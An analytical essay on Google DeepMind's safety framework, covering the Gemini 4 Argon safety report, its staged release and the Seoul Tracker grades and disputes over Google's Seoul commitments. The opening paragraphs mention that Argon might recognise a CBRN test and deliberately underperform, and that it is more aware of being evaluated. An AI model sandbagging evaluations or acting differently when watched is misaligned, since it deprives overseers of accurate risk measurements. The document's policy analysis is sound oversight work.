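Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers each of the Framework's risk domains and includes independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. It also considers whether the model might recognise a CBRN test and deliberately underperform, which is a real concern for the first step of the procedure. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

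Google concluded that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL (for biological information) and the misalignment TCL. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components are becoming automated. This is consistent with the model being below the acceleration CCL.

Google used several layers of safeguards, starting with filtering the training data and training the model further for safety. Classifiers screen activity during use, and Google monitors accounts after launch and acts against those that misuse the model. Google DeepMind tested what the safeguards covered and how well they resisted jailbreaks, for cyber harm and for chemical and biological harm. This corresponds to the residual risk step, but the results are hard for outsiders to interpret. Zvi complains that he often could not tell what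 a score meant, and that Google kept its account of the mitigations vague to protect trade secrets. In the shorter model card, Google writes that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which suggests that it has internal pass marks for at least some tests.

Google then released the model in stages. It first gave access to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, while taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported. Google said that these defenders and its own teams would get Argon without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The main safeguard against cyber misuse at this stage was therefore the choice of users. The Framework allows this because it treats small private deployments as potentially much less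 risky, but the arrangement relies on good vetting and on nobody hijacking a trusted account.

Google said it needed to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), its monitoring for misalignment and its sandboxes before releasing Argon more widely. In practice, this was the kind of hold on general release that version 1.0 described and version 3.1 no longer mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, nearly two weeks after the first defenders began to get access. Willison reported that Google also opened the model to developers and to subscribers on its $100-a-month plan.

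It is less clear whether the procedure required a safety case. A model that has *reached* the cyber or CBRN CCL needs one, and Google recommends SL2+ security for it. A model that is only *approaching* a CCL needs a response plan. Google says it cannot rule out the model approaching these levels, which leaves unclear which requirement applies to Argon. In the summary of findings that Zvi quotes, Google reports new mitigations but mentions neither a safety case nor a security level. The more cautious course would be to treat a CCL that Google can't rule out as reached, and to publish at least an outline of the resulting safety case.

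## How the Seoul Tracker graded Google on commitments I to III

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit founded in early 2024, publishes the Seoul Tracker, a report card on how well companies have carried out the Seoul commitments. Tyler Johnston, its executive director, put the tracker online on 10 February 2025, the day the companies' safety frameworks were due and the Paris summit opened. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results in a press release nine days later. The nonprofit's program manager, Jimmy Pham, said that companies that fail to keep their safety promises should not benefit from the reputation those promises bring.

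The press release doesn't give Google's overall grade or its grades for commitments I, II and III, so these remain unconfirmed. It does set an upper limit on the overall grade, and it makes general criticisms that readers can check against Google's Framework.

### What the tracker measures

The tracker assesses the sixteen original signatories on what the Midas Project calls "five key components". These are probably commitments I to V, since commitment VI treats those five as a set. Each company gets a letter grade, with F the lowest.

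Johnston described the grades as one opinionated take on the quality of the written policies and, where there was evidence, on how companies had implemented them. He asked readers not to take them too seriously. The first grades must have been mostly for the written policies, because version 2.0 of Google's Framework was six days old when the tracker appeared and Google had had little time to follow or violate it.

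The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, breaks down the tracker's result into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. No company got more than a B-, so a company could address every component and still get a middling grade for the quality of its policy.

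### What the results show about Google

Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, so Google's overall grade was B- at best. The press release names Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among the ten companies that missed at least one component. It doesn't name Google, but it doesn't list all ten, so Google could still be one of them.

Six companies got an F, but the press release doesn't explain what earned one. If the Midas Project gave Fs only to companies that had published nothing, an F for Google would be surprising, because Google had a published framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

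It also gives no company's grade for any individual commitment, so there is no confirmed basis for comparing Google with Anthropic or any other company on commitment III. An overall grade is a poor substitute because, however the scores are combined, it can hide a failure on one commitment. For example, if a grader scores each of the five components from 0 to 4 and averages them, a company that scores 3 on everything gets the same grade as one that scores 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3, even if the zero is for commitment III and the company has no mitigation plan. The Midas Project may combine its scores differently.

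The tracker most likely graded version 2.0 of the Framework. That version was current in February 2025, and Johnston quoted it when he introduced the tracker. The press release also credits "many companies including OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic" with addressing deceptive alignment, a topic Google added to the Framework in version 2.0. Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies published or changed their policies, so Google's grade may have changed since then. The date of the latest update is unconfirmed.

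### Checking the criticisms against the Framework

The Midas Project criticised all the companies as a group, saying that their risk thresholds were "vague and non-comprehensive" and that their risk management needed more work. These criticisms are relevant to all three commitments, but the Midas Project did not give them as reasons for any of Google's grades.

Version 2.0 did fairly well on commitment I. Google said it would evaluate its most powerful models regularly and, where appropriate, assess risks before and during training, which closely follows the wording of the commitment. The press release praises the companies for covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy and deceptive alignment. Google deserves slightly less credit on autonomy, because version 2.0 had just removed the Autonomy CCL. Google was weaker on outside evaluation. In version 1.0, it promised to involve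 external parties "where appropriate", and version 3.1 still leaves the use of outside experts to Google's discretion.

The criticism that Google's thresholds are vague concerns commitment II, and it is fair. Version 2.0 left words such as "significantly" undefined. In version 3.0 Google also dropped its two most concrete markers, the mass casualty event and the doubled rate of AI progress, so the criticism is stronger now than it was in February 2025.

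Google has a better answer to the criticism that its thresholds were not comprehensive. It added a CCL for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 and the lower TCLs in version 3.1. But it never restored the Autonomy CCL, and misalignment now has only a TCL. Google has also limited the Framework to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" and left other risks to its wider safety practices. That limit is defensible because the Seoul commitments are also about severe risks.

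The tracker's timing helped Google on commitment III. In version 1.0, Google adopted the principle of preparing mitigation plans in advance, but it matched mitigations to most of its thresholds only in version 2.0, days before the frameworks were due. The complaint about risk management still applied, because Google had said little about how it would decide whether its mitigations were enough. In version 3.0, Google added sections on evaluating mitigations and on its criteria for accepting risk, neither of which appears in version 2.0's contents list. These additions address the complaint that the process was incomplete, but they don't give outsiders a measurable limit, so part of the criticism still applies.

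### Can a policy with escape clauses fulfil a commitment?

When he introduced the tracker, Johnston pointed to disclaimers in Meta's and Google's policies and asked whether policies containing them really counted as fulfilling a commitment. Later improvements to the thresholds would not answer this objection.

Meta had promised to limit access to dangerous models and protect them from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Johnston thought this committed Meta to acting only when it suited the company, as companies do anyway. He also objected to the clause in version 2.0 under which Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on other organisations. He implied that the Seoul commitments did not let signatories abandon their promises if others were doing worse.

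The text of the Seoul commitments in AGORA's archive has many qualifications, such as "as appropriate", but none of them releases one signatory because another has done less. Google's clause was also broader than Meta's, because it could apply to any protocol in the Framework, while Meta's applied to a particular set of security measures.

Google has two reasonable defenses. First, commitment III asks companies to explain how they will identify and implement mitigations, and a conditional plan is still an explanation. Second, Google was open about the condition. A company with the same doubts could have looked more committed by leaving them out, and a grader shouldn't reward that.

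The second reply, Google's argument that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, would support a much narrower clause. Google could have named the protocols it might drop, the companies whose behaviour mattered and the point at which their inaction would free it from its commitment. Outsiders could then have checked whether the condition applied. As written, the clause let Google decide that afterwards, which gives other companies little reason to keep their own promises.

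Johnston welcomed companies stating their intentions in public and thought it might help lawmakers turn good practices into rules. He accepted policies that were only non-binding plans, as long as the company labelled them that way. Google had partly done so by describing the mitigations as recommendations for the industry, though that label leaves unclear what Google itself has committed to do.

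Google dropped the clause about other organisations in version 3.0. This resolves the original objection, but the allowance for comparable models keeps some of the clause's effect. The exact wording matters more now than it did in 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly uses company frameworks for outside accountability and includes them in reporting requirements. An escape clause in a voluntary policy could therefore weaken a legal duty too.

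### Gemini 2.5 Pro and what a document grade can miss

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, a month after the tracker appeared, but did not publish a model card for it until April. The delay became a political dispute in the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported on 29 August that lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments.

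The letter's main charges were that Google had published its safety information late, with a "minimal" model card that had no substantive detail about external evaluations, and that it had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind then confirmed to Time that it had not given the institute access before the model's release.

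Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company stood by its testing and reporting processes and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

The dispute is mainly about commitments I, VII and VIII. Under commitment I, companies should consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by outsiders such as independent evaluators and the companies' home governments. Under commitment VII, they should be transparent to the public, and under commitment VIII, they should explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved in assessing risks and checking adherence.

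On a strict reading, Google has a defence. Commitment VII sets no deadline for a report on a model, and commitment I does not clearly entitle the British institute to early access, because Google's home government is that of the United States and the commitment leaves room to judge what is appropriate. The campaign group PauseAI, whose UK branch organised the letter, disagreed in its background paper and called Google's conduct a violation. PauseAI is not neutral, since it wants AI development to stop. Google's London headquarters also made it a convenient target, though Meta and xAI had weaker records of publishing evaluation results.

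Even so, the letter's case is stronger than a strict reading of the commitments suggests. Assessing a model before deployment is meant to find problems while the company can still fix them or hold the model back. If the institute gets access only after release, it can't help with that decision. If the report comes out weeks late, the public uses the model without knowing what the company found. Google fell well short of the openness its commitments were meant to bring, though it didn't clearly break their wording.

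None of this would have changed a grade based only on the Framework's text, because Version 2.0 was in force when the tracker launched in February, when Google released the model in March and when the lawmakers complained in August. A grade that also covers conduct could change, but only if someone keeps monitoring the company and enough information is public.

The dispute bears indirectly on commitment III. Outside testers can find weaknesses in safeguards that a company's own staff missed, so their results are evidence of whether mitigations are sufficient. Google has since improved on this with the external testing of Gemini 4 Argon.

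### What a fuller assessment would measure

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, offers a more systematic way to grade these policies. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 more specific indicators to help graders apply them. The criteria fall into three groups:

- **Effectiveness:** whether following the framework would keep risk acceptable (credibility), and whether it would still do so as circumstances change (robustness).
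- **Adherence:** whether the company can realistically do what it promises (feasibility), whether it is likely to (compliance), and whether the staff responsible have the means to carry it out (empowerment).
- **Assurance:** whether outsiders can see what the company has committed to (transparency), and whether they can check its work (external scrutiny).

A single letter grade can't capture Google's performance across the rubric's criteria. The Midas Project's complaint about vague thresholds concerns credibility, Johnston's objection concerns compliance, and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns transparency and external scrutiny. Google could improve on one of these and get worse on another. For instance, version 3.1 strengthened the recommended security for the misuse CCLs, but the GovAI researcher's review found that the Framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external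 accountability. Version 3.1 was also the only version Google published without a press release, a small step back in transparency.

Stelling and colleagues went into more detail, with 65 weighted criteria. The detail makes it easier to see where a company lost marks, and a critic who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate. But a precise score can look more objective than the judgements behind it, since two graders can still disagree about whether a threshold is clear.

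More recent grades also cover company conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had given Google DeepMind a C in its AI Safety Index, level with OpenAI and just behind Anthropic's C+. The reviewers found that all three companies, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This is consistent with Google's removal of the wording on holds from the Framework. But the C is for the company's safety work in general, a broader subject than the tracker's, so it can't be used as a grade on commitment III.

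Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their rubric, which are a survey of experts, a Delphi study and an audit. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see what the others said and then revise their own answers. Surveys and Delphi studies would both reduce the influence of any one person's opinion, which Johnston acknowledged as a weakness of the tracker, but the experts would still depend on what Google chose to publish. In an audit, reviewers with access to the company could check whether the promised security and safeguards were in place when a model reached a threshold.
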